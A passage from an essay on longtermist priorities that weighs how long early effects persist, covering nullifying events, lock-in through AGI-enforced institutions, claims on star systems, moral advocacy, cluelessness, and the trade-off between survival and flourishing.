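Unrelated later events could also erase early effects. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2020) models these as *exogenous nullifying events*, after which it no longer matters whether an earlier action succeeded. Suppose a campaign wins rights for digital minds. A later coup might abolish those rights, or the society might have granted them anyway a few centuries later. In either case, the campaign would from then on make no difference to whether digital minds have rights.

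If these events happen at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). The expected benefit of an action is then

*p* × ∫ *v*(*t*) e^(−*rt*) d*t*,

where *p* is how much the action raises the probability of the better state at the start, and *v*(*t*) is how much better that state is than the alternative in year *t*.

If an effect has a 0.1% chance of disappearing completely each year, it has about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000. On average it lasts 1,000 years, which is a millionth of a billion-year future. So if one society is better than another by 0.2 on the scale where a best feasible future is worth 1, and each year counts equally, the expected difference between their whole histories is only 0.0000002.

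Tarsney begins his model a thousand years from now, because he thinks we may have more detailed knowledge of causes and effects in the period before then. In his worked example, he uses deliberately cautious assumptions to compare spending a million dollars on the survival of civilisation with giving the money to very poor people. If people eventually settle other stars, spending on survival is better as long as nullifying events happen less often than about once every 5,500 years. If people never leave the solar system, the events have to happen less often than once every 25 million years.

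Space makes a large difference because the number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of time, so an effect that lasts longer also applies to a much larger civilisation. Over some ranges, if events that would cancel an action's effect are ten times rarer, the action is about ten thousand times as valuable.

Tarsney expects changes to institutions and values to fade faster than changes to the chance of survival, because later people can more easily undo them, or make them if earlier people failed to. But even the effects of extinction may not be permanent, because another civilisation could replace ours. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives a better than even chance that another species would rebuild civilisation on Earth if humans died out and most other mammals survived. It gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe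 if no civilisation arose on Earth again. If these replacements were as good as we are, preventing extinction would be worth perhaps 75% less than it first appears.

### How differences could become permanent

Assuming a constant rate of nullifying events is reasonable if the future resembles the past. Forethought thinks it may not, and compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in one slot. Societies have kept changing partly because rulers die, can't choose their successors' values, and can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. Inventions, disasters, rebellions and foreign enemies have also upset rulers' plans. Future technology could remove most of these causes of change.

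Forethought is looking for effects with *persistent path-dependence*, meaning effects that could easily not have happened, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change how good we should expect the future to be. *Lock-in* is the extreme case, an event after which certain values, institutions or shares of power become effectively permanent. It doesn't have to stop all change. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might later change beyond recognition, but the range of likely futures could still depend on which country had dominated.

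Ordinary institutions can last a long time. The American founders' liberal values, for example, have survived in modified form for over two centuries. That is still very short compared with a million years, and the arguments for much longer persistence depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

One method uses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better than humans. Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last for ever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, puts it in charge of the army and police, and stores copies in many places. As the working systems learn and change, the government can reload the original to check that they still have the same goals. Forethought, which takes the argument from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, compares this to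 summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Rival countries could enforce a treaty this way if each could inspect the other's AI systems.

Nobody can yet give an AI system a complicated goal and be confident that it will keep that goal for centuries. Even if the original system stayed faithful, it might not know how to apply its constitution to the world a million years later, and two loyal copies of it could disagree about what the founders would have wanted.

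Rulers could also last longer, or reproduce themselves more exactly. Forethought imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate his personality and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Biological rulers could similarly persist if medicine stopped ageing, and people who could edit their own minds might make themselves permanently certain of their religion or loyal to their party. A government that could design its citizens could make them want what it wanted, so it would hardly need to watch them. All of this would need far better control over minds or ageing than anyone has now.

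A well-meaning majority, not just a tyrant, could use these methods. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, the majority could stop it by designing children who share its opinions.

### Claims on the stars

Early claims in space could last even if nobody tried to make them permanent. The argument depends on *defence-dominance*, meaning that territory is much easier to hold than to conquer. Castles gave defenders this advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them, but defenders of star systems might keep it even when there is nothing left to invent. *Beyond Existential Risk* mentions the enormous distances between stars, the difficulty of hitting a target precisely from light years away, and the dust clouds that defenders could put in an attacker's path.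 Defenders could also threaten to destroy whatever the attackers hoped to take.

If this is right, the rule for the first division could matter for as long as civilisation lasts. An auction, for example, would favour whoever was richest when settlement began. Owners might later sell or give away stars, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one. Forethought estimates that the Sun's total output over minutes or hours would be enough energy to send small craft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond. Each craft would carry an AGI and tiny robots that could build an industry on arrival. Engineers would have to invent the craft, the robots and a way to collect that much energy.

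Any claim that star systems will favour defenders is a guess about weapons nobody has designed. Dust clouds also wouldn't protect against rebels already inside a system, so its owners would still need one of the other methods to stay in power.

### Short-term power

A government may not need any of this technology when it takes power. If its leaders are very likely to stay in power for 10 years, they can use that time to make another 20 years likely, then another 40, and so on. Forethought calls this *lock-in escape velocity*.

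A regime is much more likely to last if its annual risk of falling declines over time than if the risk stays constant. Suppose that a regime has a 10% chance of falling in each term, and that the first term lasts 10 years and each later term is twice as long as the one before. Its chance of lasting twenty terms, or about ten million years, is 0.9^20, or 12%. If every term were 10 years long, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be about one in 38,000. The case for persistence therefore depends on whether rulers can keep making themselves safer, which no past regime managed for long.

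Forethought expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how uncertain we are about it, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or AI taking control. If the standard deviation is now 0.3, for example, the variance is 0.09, and a fall of a third is 0.03. By a standard result in probability, 0.03 is also the variance of the forecasts that well-informed people might make in 2100. Its square root is 0.17, so their forecast would typically differ from today's by about 0.17. The one-third estimate is a personal judgement. *Beyond Existential Risk* is less specific, calling lock-in this century reasonably likely, and at least as likely as extinction.

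### Can people stop competition without fixing their values?

Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong agreements among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If each has a 40% chance of arising when the ones before it haven't, there is a 22% chance that none will. If competition always leads to an evolutionary future in their absence, the chance of such a future is at least 22%.

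*Beyond Existential Risk* is more hopeful, because future people will probably understand the forces of cultural evolution and can coordinate against them. But understanding a problem isn't enough to solve it. Governments, for example, understand the dangers of nuclear weapons well and still can't agree to give them up.

These three safeguards can also make early differences last. Competition will erase those differences only if nobody ever stops it, and whether anybody does may depend on what people do early on.

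A treaty could stop competition by banning conquest and limiting how fast anyone reproduces, while otherwise letting people live as they like. But the limits would have to be permanent, because if they ever lapsed, the fastest breeders could take over. The parties would also have to settle whether copying oneself counts as reproduction, which beings have rights, and who can amend the treaty. A body strong enough to enforce the limits on every group would be strong enough to impose much more. Forethought warns that a world could start by agreeing on minimal moral norms and be drawn step by step into much more thorough lock-in.

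Strong defences could stop competition without any agreement, and each owner's values would still be free to change. But the defences would protect whoever held territory when the race for it ended, and people who cared only about expansion might have an advantage in that race.

How much the race changes people depends on how long it lasts. At close to the speed of light, settlers could reach the whole Milky Way in roughly 130,000 years. In the earlier example, the share of settlers who care only about expansion would grow in that time from one in a million to about four in a million. A short race therefore preserves most initial differences, unless the advantage of caring only about expansion is far greater than 0.1% a century.

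### Fading and lock-in together

Someone who is unsure whether lock-in will happen should expect early effects to fade much more slowly than the usual rate suggests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an early difference becomes permanent, and a 90% chance that it faces nullifying events at a rate of 0.1% a year. After 10,000 years, the expected remainder is just over 10%, nearly all of it from the possibility of lock-in. Averaging the two rates first would wrongly give 0.09% a year and a remainder of only about 0.01%. Tarsney makes the general point that when the rate is uncertain, the lowest possible rates matter more and more as time passes.

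The 10% has to be the chance that a *particular* difference becomes permanent, which is lower than the chance that something becomes permanent. Lock-in can erase earlier effects as well as preserve them. If reformers win rights for digital minds in 2040 and a dictator permanently sets laws that deny those rights in 2090, the reform makes no lasting difference unless it influenced who came to power or what they wanted.

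### Differences in value and differences in character

A difference can also last forever without making either future better than the other. For example, two otherwise identical civilisations might always have different official languages.

Tarsney discusses a less obvious version of this problem. A large civilisation's existence might be very stable even though its good institutions are not, so that it moves unpredictably between better and worse periods. Suppose that good periods are worth 0.8, bad ones 0.2, and every civilisation eventually spends half its time in each. Over a long enough history, every civilisation will average about 0.5, however well it begins. Making sure that a civilisation begins well would then improve only its first period.

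The same problem arises for claims in space. On a linear view, the future is better if more of the stars belong to people who would put them to the best use, but that gain lasts only if the owners' values do. If the owners' values drift until every territory is equally likely to be put to the best use, the gain would disappear even if the borders lasted forever.

Only the features that keep producing value need to last, and much else may be able to change. If open debate tends to correct people's mistakes, a permanent rule protecting it could make a civilisation better for as long as the civilisation lasted, even if its laws, religions and borders kept changing. A permanent ban on questioning the founders could likewise do lasting harm.

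## Can we tell in advance which futures would be better?

Knowing that a rule will last for ever doesn't help anyone make a decision unless there is some way to tell today whether the rule will do more good than harm. The value of the future is predictable in expectation if something people can already observe shifts the odds between better and worse outcomes, even if nobody can foresee how things will turn out. Similarly, doctors can't say which smokers will get lung cancer, and most never do, but they know that smoking makes it much more likely.

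Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a mostly great future is 5% if people rush their irreversible decisions and 8% if they reflect widely first. If mostly great futures are worth 0.7 on average and all others 0.05, reflection raises the expected value from 0.0825 to 0.102, though the chance of missing a mostly great future is still 92%.

The 8% could itself be an average. Perhaps there is a 60% chance that reflection works as hoped and raises the chance of a mostly great future to 11%, and a 40% chance that it backfires and lowers it to 3.5%. Someone could then favour reflection while thinking it quite likely to do harm. With these figures, reflection is worth choosing if its chance of working is above 20%.

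Nobody can measure such numbers directly. To distinguish 5% from 8% with a standard statistical test, a researcher would have to observe about a thousand civilisations of each kind to the end, and we can observe only part of the history of one. The evidence has to come from smaller cases, such as experiments and the histories of particular countries, along with an explanation of why the same thing would happen on a larger scale.

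A feature can also predict a good future without helping to cause it. Suppose rich and peaceful societies reflect more, and also do better for other reasons. Widespread reflection would then be a good sign, but encouraging it might not improve the future at all.

### What the people in control want

People usually get more of what they aim at than of what they don't, so the obvious predictor is the values of those in control. Brian Tomasik put this into arithmetic in a 2013 essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. His example is Bob, a utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with *utilitronium*, matter arranged to produce as much wellbeing as possible. Suppose that *N* people compete to shape the future, that *U* of them share Bob's aim, and that people settle space with probability *P*. If the competitors divide the resources equally, or if each has an equal chance of deciding everything,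 the expected value of the future by Bob's standards is roughly

*P* × *U*/*N*,

where a universe full of utilitronium counts as 1 and a universe without any counts as 0. A 10% rise in the number of supporters therefore raises the expected value by 10%. If Bob has 5,000 allies he needs only 500 more, but if he has 50 million he needs another five million. Tomasik concluded that people with rare values could often do more by spreading them than by working to prevent extinction, which nearly everyone already wants to prevent.

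This result depends heavily on giving futures without utilitronium zero value. Tomasik considers what happens if they have some small value *E* by Bob's standards. If *E* is 0.0001 and Bob's allies are one person in 100,000, futures without utilitronium supply about ten elevenths of the expected value, and 10% more allies would raise it by less than 1%. Tomasik replies that such a tiny group could easily grow many times over.

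Most people think a universe of utilitronium would be pointless or even dystopian, so by their standards Bob's campaign makes the future worse. They could also use his arithmetic to justify campaigning for their own values. Tomasik mentions egoists who want many happy copies of themselves, evangelists who could simulate vast numbers of tiny converts, and people who want more cheesecake. The arithmetic supports the claim that people's values predict how good the future will be by the standards of a given moral view, but it doesn't help anyone who doesn't know which view is right.

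### Should people promote their own values?

Christiano (2013), in *Against moral advocacy*, thought this kind of campaign was a mistake. He wrote that changing society's long-term values was probably not a reasonable goal, because even if it were possible it "would not be particularly desirable". His reasons are mostly about cooperation. In passages quoted in *Considerations for growing the pie*, he contrasts using one's resources to enlarge the whole pie with using them to enlarge one's own share.

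An example shows why the difference matters. Two groups with opposed aims each own half of the world's resources, which total 1. Each can use its spare effort either to add 0.1 to the total or to win five percentage points of the total from the other group by persuasion. If both try persuasion, their efforts cancel out. The table shows how much the first group ends up with in each case.

| | Second group enlarges the pie | Second group campaigns |
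|---|---|---|
| First group enlarges the pie | 0.60 | 0.495 |
| First group campaigns | 0.605 | 0.50 |

Each group does slightly better by campaigning, whatever the other does. But if both campaign, each gets 0.50 instead of the 0.60 it would get if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party makes the choice that is better for itself and both end up worse off.

Christiano thinks groups in this position have good reasons to cooperate. If people didn't know which group they would belong to, they would all choose the larger total. He also asks whether you should impose a large loss on someone for your own gain if that person is a perfect copy of you, created a few seconds ago and facing the same choice. Such cases persuaded him that he should often cooperate even when he can't realistically expect the other side to reciprocate. Altruists also have a practical reason to cooperate,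 because they depend on other people's help and will get more of it for projects that most people consider good. Finally, he is inclined to give some weight to what others would want after reflection, even where it differs from what he would want.

One commenter on *Considerations for growing the pie* replies that the biggest winners in real life persuade everyone else to enlarge the pie while arranging to take it for themselves. The commenter suggests inventing mechanisms to prevent this, like the free software licences that stop a project's leader from shutting out the people who did the work.

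Tomasik later added a note to the top of his essay saying that he now disagrees with it insofar as it encourages people to defect in prisoner's dilemmas with many parties. He had resisted Christiano's arguments at first, but came to find the strategic case for compromise more persuasive. He thinks pure self-promotion uses up resources that could go to projects that benefit all sides. He made an exception for using arguments and thought experiments to help people discover what they really care about, which he thinks everyone should welcome.

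Tobias Baumann, in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, defends more than that. He points out that the values people campaign for are hardly ever exact opposites, so one group's gain need not be another's loss. A believer in animal welfare who wins over an egoist has probably made nobody worse off. People can also handle moral disagreement workably, as they already do, by arguing for their own priorities and then compromising in a parliament. This may fall short of the theoretical ideal, but it doesn't require anyone to stay silent.

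Christiano's argument doesn't challenge the predictive claim, because a contest over shares is worth entering or avoiding only if it matters who wins. But he also doubted that today's campaigns would have much effect on the distant future. He guessed that convincing another 10% of the world to share his values would raise the value of the future by less than 1% through its effect on values in that distant future. Baumann discusses one reason for such doubts, that technology may drive moral change. If industrialisation ended slavery by making it obsolete, and abolitionism was mostly a by-product, then you could have predicted a good deal about a society's future from its opinion of slavery, but changing that opinion earlier would have had much less effect. He thinks the influence runs both ways, and gives the example of concern for animals speeding up the development of cultivated meat.

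### Concern for every being that can suffer

One way to widen people's moral concern is to win sympathy for beings that few people now take seriously, such as farmed fish, wild animals and digital minds. This matters because powerful people have used weaker beings for labour, food and entertainment throughout history, and a civilisation that can manufacture minds will have new opportunities to do the same. If those minds can suffer and nobody cares, their owners have no reason to spend money on their comfort.

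Even a little concern for animals or digital minds might prevent much of their suffering. Baumann notes that societies that care little about animals still stun them before slaughter and have basic welfare laws, and he thinks such measures prevent a large fraction of the suffering. If a small minority can win the easiest improvements, going from no concern to slight concern may matter more than going from slight concern to great concern. He adds that the concern has to be consistent. People who love dogs do little for pigs, and they could likewise treat a digital companion kindly while ignoring the welfare of the programs that run their factories.

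The evidence that today's sympathies would carry over is thin. Campaigners can count, with difficulty, how many people give up meat, but nobody knows whether those people's great-grandchildren will be kinder to mining software, which has no face. People have extended moral concern to more groups over the past few centuries, and one might expect this to continue. The online essay *Value evolution* develops the earlier objection that people judge progress by their own values. It asks readers to describe a possible history in which a whole society believed for a century that its ancestors' values were better than its own, yet kept its own values. If no such history is possible, a society's belief that its values have improved is no evidence that they have.

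This is partly right, though societies can come close to the supposedly impossible case. Confucian scholars treated the early Zhou dynasty as a moral model for some two thousand years, although they usually complained that people no longer lived up to the old values. The blog Cold Takes appeals to particular cases instead of the overall trend. It expects most readers, including those who reject objective moral truth, to agree that growing acceptance of homosexuality was progress, and suggests that people who notice such changes might anticipate the next one. This is useful to people who share that judgement, but it gives no independent evidence to those who reject it.

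Anyone who thinks that digital minds have no moral standing, or that distinctively human values matter most, could take this predictor as a sign of a worse future rather than a better one. It can point to a worse future even for people who agree about who matters. The more a society cares about digital minds, the more an extortionist can gain by threatening to torment them. Baumann also observes that many animal rights advocates support preserving wilderness, which would be a mistake if most wild animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness.

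### Cruel rulers, and how rare they are

Cruelty seems safer to measure, since few moral views favor it. *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, 2020) argues that people with strong psychopathic, narcissistic, manipulative and sadistic traits are especially dangerous if they gain power. Such people want power more than most and have fewer scruples about how they get it. Once in charge, they can purge their rivals, and they may enjoy the harm they do. Hitler, Stalin and Mao are the standard examples. If 1% of people had these traits and were ten times as likely as everyone else to become rulers, about 9% of rulers would have them.

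The historical evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a small number of regimes, and historians diagnose the rulers from a distance, already knowing what they did. We also don't know how many equally malevolent politicians held office in countries with strong courts and did little damage. If there were many, the courts matter more than the personalities. Screening candidates for dangerous personalities could also be abused. The Soviet Union confined political dissidents in psychiatric hospitals, and a ruler with an official personality test could use it against his opponents.

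People can also fail to see the danger until late. In *Beware underestimating the probability of very bad outcomes*, Magnus Vinding suspects that people in Germany would once have thought it very unlikely that their country would commit atrocities on the scale it later did. He adds that they may have had no more reason to expect moral collapse than we have today.

In *The Expected Value of Extinction Risk Reduction Is Positive* (2018), Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that future people with some concern for others will mostly use their power to make the world better, because hardly anyone wants to make it worse for its own sake. Baumann likewise says that nobody wants to minimise total welfare. If people put 10% of all resources into deliberately doing good and 0.1% into deliberately doing harm, with equal efficiency, the good would outweigh the harm a hundredfold.

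But that comparison omits the other 89.9%, which people use for their own purposes. If those uses cause incidental harm at about a ninth of the rate at which altruists do good, the total falls to zero. If harm counts for ten times as much as good, 1% of the altruists' rate is enough. Harm on this scale isn't hard to imagine. Farmers and shoppers don't want animals to suffer, but billions do because people want cheap meat. Future owners of digital workers might find that punishment motivates the workers better than reward does.

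Anthony DiGiovanni's long 2021 critique of the optimistic argument gives a much larger role to moral views that prioritize preventing suffering. On such views, the rarity of sadists offers little reassurance. People who consider themselves altruists may also create suffering on purpose, because they think wrongdoers deserve it or because a threat works only if they are prepared to carry it out.

People who want bliss can design for it, but no one is trying to intensify suffering that arises as a side effect. How much this asymmetry matters depends on the tail of the distribution of value, the same uncertain quantity that determined how much value would be lost if people's values were slightly wrong. If designed bliss is a thousand times as efficient as incidental suffering, the bliss that altruists create easily outweighs the suffering that everyone else carelessly causes, even when suffering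 counts for ten times as much as happiness, but if it is only five times as efficient, it doesn't, even when the two count equally.

### Many rulers or few

Concentrated power makes it more likely that nobody in charge holds the right moral view, and leaves fewer people able to object when those in charge make mistakes. But concentrating power doesn't obviously lower the expected value of the future. In the earlier example where each ruler has a 10% chance of choosing the best use of resources, the expected value on a linear view is the same with one ruler as with a hundred.

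If the value of the future has an upper limit, dividing resources among many rulers can make it much more likely that the future comes close to that limit. Suppose that using a twentieth of all resources well is enough for nearly all possible value, that the rest do no harm, and that each ruler has a 10% chance of using their resources well. A single ruler then has a 10% chance of achieving nearly all possible value, while a hundred independent rulers with equal shares have about a 98% chance between them.

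Concentration of power is also a concern on linear views, because people who seize control of the world are not a random sample of humanity. If ruthless people are half as likely as others to choose the best use of resources, concentration through a coup halves the expected value of the future. The evidence for this is much the same as the evidence for malevolent rulers, and it has the same weaknesses.

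Some people would expect the future to be better if power were concentrated. A ruler who cares about goods that everyone values can provide them without anybody's agreement, which a million independent landowners can't do. Someone who thinks most people treat animals monstrously might also trust a small enlightened council more than the voters. But anyone confident of an unpopular moral view could make the same argument, and they can't all be right. *Considerations for growing the pie* suggests that you think of giving power to yourself or your friends as giving it to thoughtful, well-meaning peers who may keep disagreeing with you about important things. On this view, expecting even your friends to use power perfectly is optimistic.

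### Openness to correction

A society that lets people criticise its rules has more chances to notice its mistakes, but also to abandon something good. Suppose a society with a bad institution has a 2% chance per century of replacing it with a good one, and a society with a good institution has a 1% chance per century of losing it. In the long run, good institutions will be in place about two thirds of the time. If openness doubles both chances, that proportion stays the same. If it doubles only the chance of replacing a bad institution, the proportion rises to 80%. So openness predicts a better future only if argument and experience tend to favour better views over worse ones.

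Experiments provide some evidence of how careful thought affects moral judgement. Huang, Greene and Bazerman, in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, ran seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. They asked people to reason from behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", choosing without knowing which of the affected people they would be. Those who did were more willing to donate to a more effective charity, to save the larger number of people in a medical dilemma, and to support a policy requiring driverless cars to minimise total harm.

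These results show that a particular way of thinking can move people's judgements in a consistent direction, which an account of moral progress needs, but they don't establish that the direction is right. The researchers describe it as favouring the greater good, and a utilitarian will agree. Someone who believes it is wrong to sacrifice one person to save several could conclude that the exercise leads people astray. A short exercise in an experiment is also very different from a civilisation's reflection over centuries.

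The main opponents of openness are people who are already sure of their views. A believer who thinks that salvation depends on one faith has good reason to fear a society in which children can argue themselves out of it. Someone without a religion who distrusts their ability to resist clever but bad arguments might also sensibly stop reflecting on some convictions that seem too important to lose. Openness has an advantage over the other predictors for people who are unsure which moral view is correct. They can support it without settling that question, as long as they think later people will be somewhat more likely than they are to get it right.

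### Cluelessness

These mechanisms all concern tendencies, and one may doubt that anyone can know how they add up over a million years. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Even trivial acts may have enormous, unforeseeable consequences, because almost everything we do affects who meets whom and which children are born. In Cato Unbound's *A Strange Argument for the Commonplace* (2019), the philosopher Agnes Callard compares acting for the sake of effects in a thousand years to operating a puppet that operates another puppet, and so on, towards some form of happiness that she may not even be able to imagine as good.

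Greaves answered part of this worry in her paper *Cluelessness* (2016). If you help someone across the road, you may change the future of the world, but you have no more reason to think you will cause a tyrant's birth than that you will prevent one. The possibilities are symmetrical, so you can ignore them. She calls this *simple* cluelessness. She thinks the harder cases involve *complex* cluelessness, where there are reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria, for example, systematically affects population and economic growth, and people disagree about whether those effects are good.

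Most of the candidate predictors are in the second category. Widespread reflection gives people time to find their mistakes, but it also gives would-be tyrants time to prepare. These effects aren't symmetrical, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. In the earlier example, reflection is worth choosing if the chance that it works is above 20%. If someone can only narrow that chance to between 10% and 60%, the chance of a mostly great future is between 4.25% and 8% with reflection, compared with 5% without it. Some of the probabilities they consider reasonable favour reflection and others count against it. On one influential account of rational choice, they then have no grounds for preferring either option.

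Critics of cluelessness usually answer that people have to act, that a best guess is better than none, and that anyone pressed to bet would name a number. That may be so, but such a number can easily change with the person's mood, and here a small change reverses the conclusion.

The problem is worse if we can't list the possibilities. DiGiovanni has defended this argument from *unawareness*, most recently in posts from 2026. To calculate an expected value, people need to know an action's possible outcomes, and a person in 1500 could hardly have listed nuclear war or digital minds. Suppose that the futures anyone has thought of have a combined probability of 30%, and that reflection improves them by 0.02 on average, which adds 0.006 to the expected value. If reflection makes the remaining, unimagined futures worse by 0.01 on average, that subtracts 0.007, and the total is negative. Nobody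 can rule this out, since nobody knows what those futures are.

*Recent Topic Activity*, an Effective Altruism Forum page, lists two possible responses to cluelessness that DiGiovanni mentions. *Bracketing* means setting aside the effects we are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. This can justify curing a blind child, but if the effects set aside are the distant ones, we can't use it to judge which long-run futures are better. A *metaepistemic wager* is a bet about which standards of evidence are correct. If the sceptical standards are right, no option is better supported than another, so people may as well act on the standards that do support some options over others. But different non-sceptical standards may support opposite choices.

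Good values may help more than either proposal. Baumann argues that most plans for improving the distant future depend on detailed guesses about events, such as which technology will prove decisive, but that increasing the number of compassionate people does not. Compassionate people can respond to problems that nobody today has imagined, and will usually do something useful about them. This is a reason, though only a modest one, to think that reflection and concern for others would also do some good in the unimagined futures. Kind people have often supported disastrous policies, and they may be especially likely to misjudge what helps in an unfamiliar world.

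### Evidence from past reforms

David Manheim (2025) raises a more practical objection in *But is increasing the value of futures tractable?* He argues that we have very little evidence about what works to guide the future, apart from avoiding extinction. Societies, technologies and moral beliefs interact in ways that grow harder to predict over centuries. He suspects that most interventions would do good in many plausible futures and harm in many others, and we don't know which of those futures are more likely.

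Nick Laing replied with a list of movements that did make the future better, including the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage, the ban on poison gas in war and free treatment for HIV. He noted that most of these campaigners wanted a concrete change in law or custom in their own time, and that the lasting benefits followed. Manheim mostly agreed, though he thought Laing overstated the role of protest. The list is encouraging about reforms whose benefits were visible to the people demanding them. But Laing listed only successes, judged by his own values, and left out moral reforms that went badly, such as Prohibition in the United States and many of the twentieth century's revolutions.

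Another commenter, Tyler John, argued that anyone who thinks survival is very valuable must already have some idea of what people will do with the future, and that some of what they assume could presumably be changed. Manheim answered that people can want to prevent extinction without any such idea, for instance because they care about the next two or three centuries. Both points seem right. John's applies to people whose case for survival depends on the distant future being very good, because they can't consistently claim to know nothing about what would make it good.

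Derek Shiller, replying to the same post, expects technology to help people design institutions that last, but people would still have to work out which goals to build into them. MacAskill has compared present-day society to molten glass, which can be blown into many shapes before it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) describes two of his claims as contentious: that society is now relatively plastic and that people can shape its future values. Even if he is right about both, people would still need to know which values would make the future better.

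Knowing that an event would have a lasting effect on the future doesn't tell us whether that effect would be good or bad. A cure for ageing, for example, could hold back moral progress by keeping old rulers in place, but people who lived for thousands of years might also learn from their own mistakes. An event can even have a huge and permanent effect on what can happen without changing the expected value of the future. Suppose the value of the future is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its expected value is 0.5. If an event narrows the range to between 0.4 and 0.6, the expected value is still 0.5.

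### A target or a direction?

Perhaps people can improve the future step by step without knowing what the best future looks like. A reader put this case to Moorhouse in the *Better Futures* discussion thread in April 2026, when the Effective Altruism Forum held a week of discussion of the essays (Tremlett 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*). The reader accepted that near-best futures are rare, but disliked the comparison with a voyage to an island, and compared society instead to a ship already drifting through better and worse regions of the sea. According to the essays, a crew that steers for the island will probably miss it. The reader argued that the crew would do better to improve the ship so that it moves reliably towards better water, and accept that it may never reach the island.

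Moorhouse agreed that the island comparison can mislead, because how well things go on board also matters, outcomes may not divide neatly into success and failure, and the value of a voyage could depend on the route. He also thought it plausible that the plan with the best chance of reaching a great future could have a lower expected value than other plans. Gathering all power in one place and hoping that its holder makes the right decisions might be such a plan, since it does harm if the holder decides wrongly. He defended aiming for great futures only as a rule of thumb. He added that if maximising expected value requires a desperate gamble on a slim chance of a great future, people can reasonably deny that the gamble is right.

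He hopes that the two approaches recommend similar things in practice. For instance, concentrated power looks bad under both. Such agreement is plausible for several of the predictors above, since a cruel ruler or a ban on criticism would make most people's lives worse within a few years and also lower the odds of a great future later.

Making small reforms takes less foresight than aiming at a particular future, because people can try a reform in one country, see what it does, and reverse it if necessary. But they need just as much moral judgement to decide which changes are improvements. A society that judges reforms by how contented its citizens are could improve steadily by that measure for centuries without noticing that it was mistreating its digital minds.

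The philosopher Gerald Gaus warned in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* that the nearest improvement may lie in the opposite direction from the best society. Suppose that one reform would take a civilisation from 0.05 to 0.10 and leave it there permanently. Another would take it down to 0.03, with some chance of a later rise to 0.80. If that chance is 10%, the second reform has the higher expected value, at 0.107. If it is 9%, the first reform is slightly better. Nobody facing this choice could estimate the chance to within a percentage point.

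## What does the answer change about priorities?

People planning a career or giving away a fortune have to choose without precise odds. Those who care about the long run often advise working on survival first. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses an imagined decision about world government to show how that advice can go wrong.

In the example, small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone on Earth. If governments form a strong world government, the risk of extinction from these weapons this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every future time. Maxipok is the rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Someone who follows it would choose the world government, because a 5% loss isn't drastic enough to count as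 such a catastrophe.

To see why this is a mistake, we can put the numbers into the formula for the gain from an action:

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

Here *x* is forming the world government and *b* is carrying on without one. As before, *P* is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. If we ignore all other dangers, *P*_b is 0.99, *P*ₓ is 1, and *K*ₓ is 0.95 × *K*_b. The first term, which the paper calls *existential impact*, is then 0.01 × *K*_b, and the second, *trajectory impact*, is −0.05 × *K*_b. The total is −0.04 × *K*_b, so the world government makes the future worse in expectation even though it prevents extinction.

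The two options would be equally good if the permanent loss were 1%. In general, a loss of up to *r* is worth accepting to eliminate a risk of *r*. For example, if the weapons had a 10% chance of killing everyone, a 5% loss would be worth accepting to eliminate that risk. The value of *K*_b doesn't affect the comparison, because it multiplies both terms.

Maxipok's verdict also depends on how the loss is distributed. Suppose the world government has a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny worth nothing, and otherwise does no harm. The expected value is still 0.95 × *K*_b, but the tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, so a follower of Maxipok would reject the government. Maxipok gives the wrong answer in the original example because the harm is a small loss in every surviving future.

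### Survival and flourishing

Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Philip Trammell, uses a simpler model to compare whole areas of work. The expected value of the future is approximately

*S* × *F*.

On a scale where a best feasible future is worth 1, *S* ("surviving") is the probability that nothing happens by 2100 that practically guarantees a future within 0.001 of zero. *F* ("flourishing") is the expected value of the future if people avoid such an outcome both this century and later. The model leaves out the chance of surviving after 2100 because it assumes that nobody can affect that chance today, so the chance reduces the value of every option by the same proportion.

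MacAskill gives an example in which *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, so the expected value is 0.08. Eliminating all the risk this century would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

These numbers are close to his own estimates. He once put *F* below 1% and later at 5–10%. In a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, he puts it at 10% or less, and existential risk this century at slightly under 20%. The figures for *F* are personal judgements about moral theories, future people's motives and the prospects for trade, and nobody can check them against data. Someone who thinks value probably has a low limit could reasonably put *F* at 80% or 90%.

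The table shows how much this matters if *S* stays at 80%.

| *F* | Gain from eliminating all risk | Gain from raising *F* to 100% | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01 | 0.76 | 76 |
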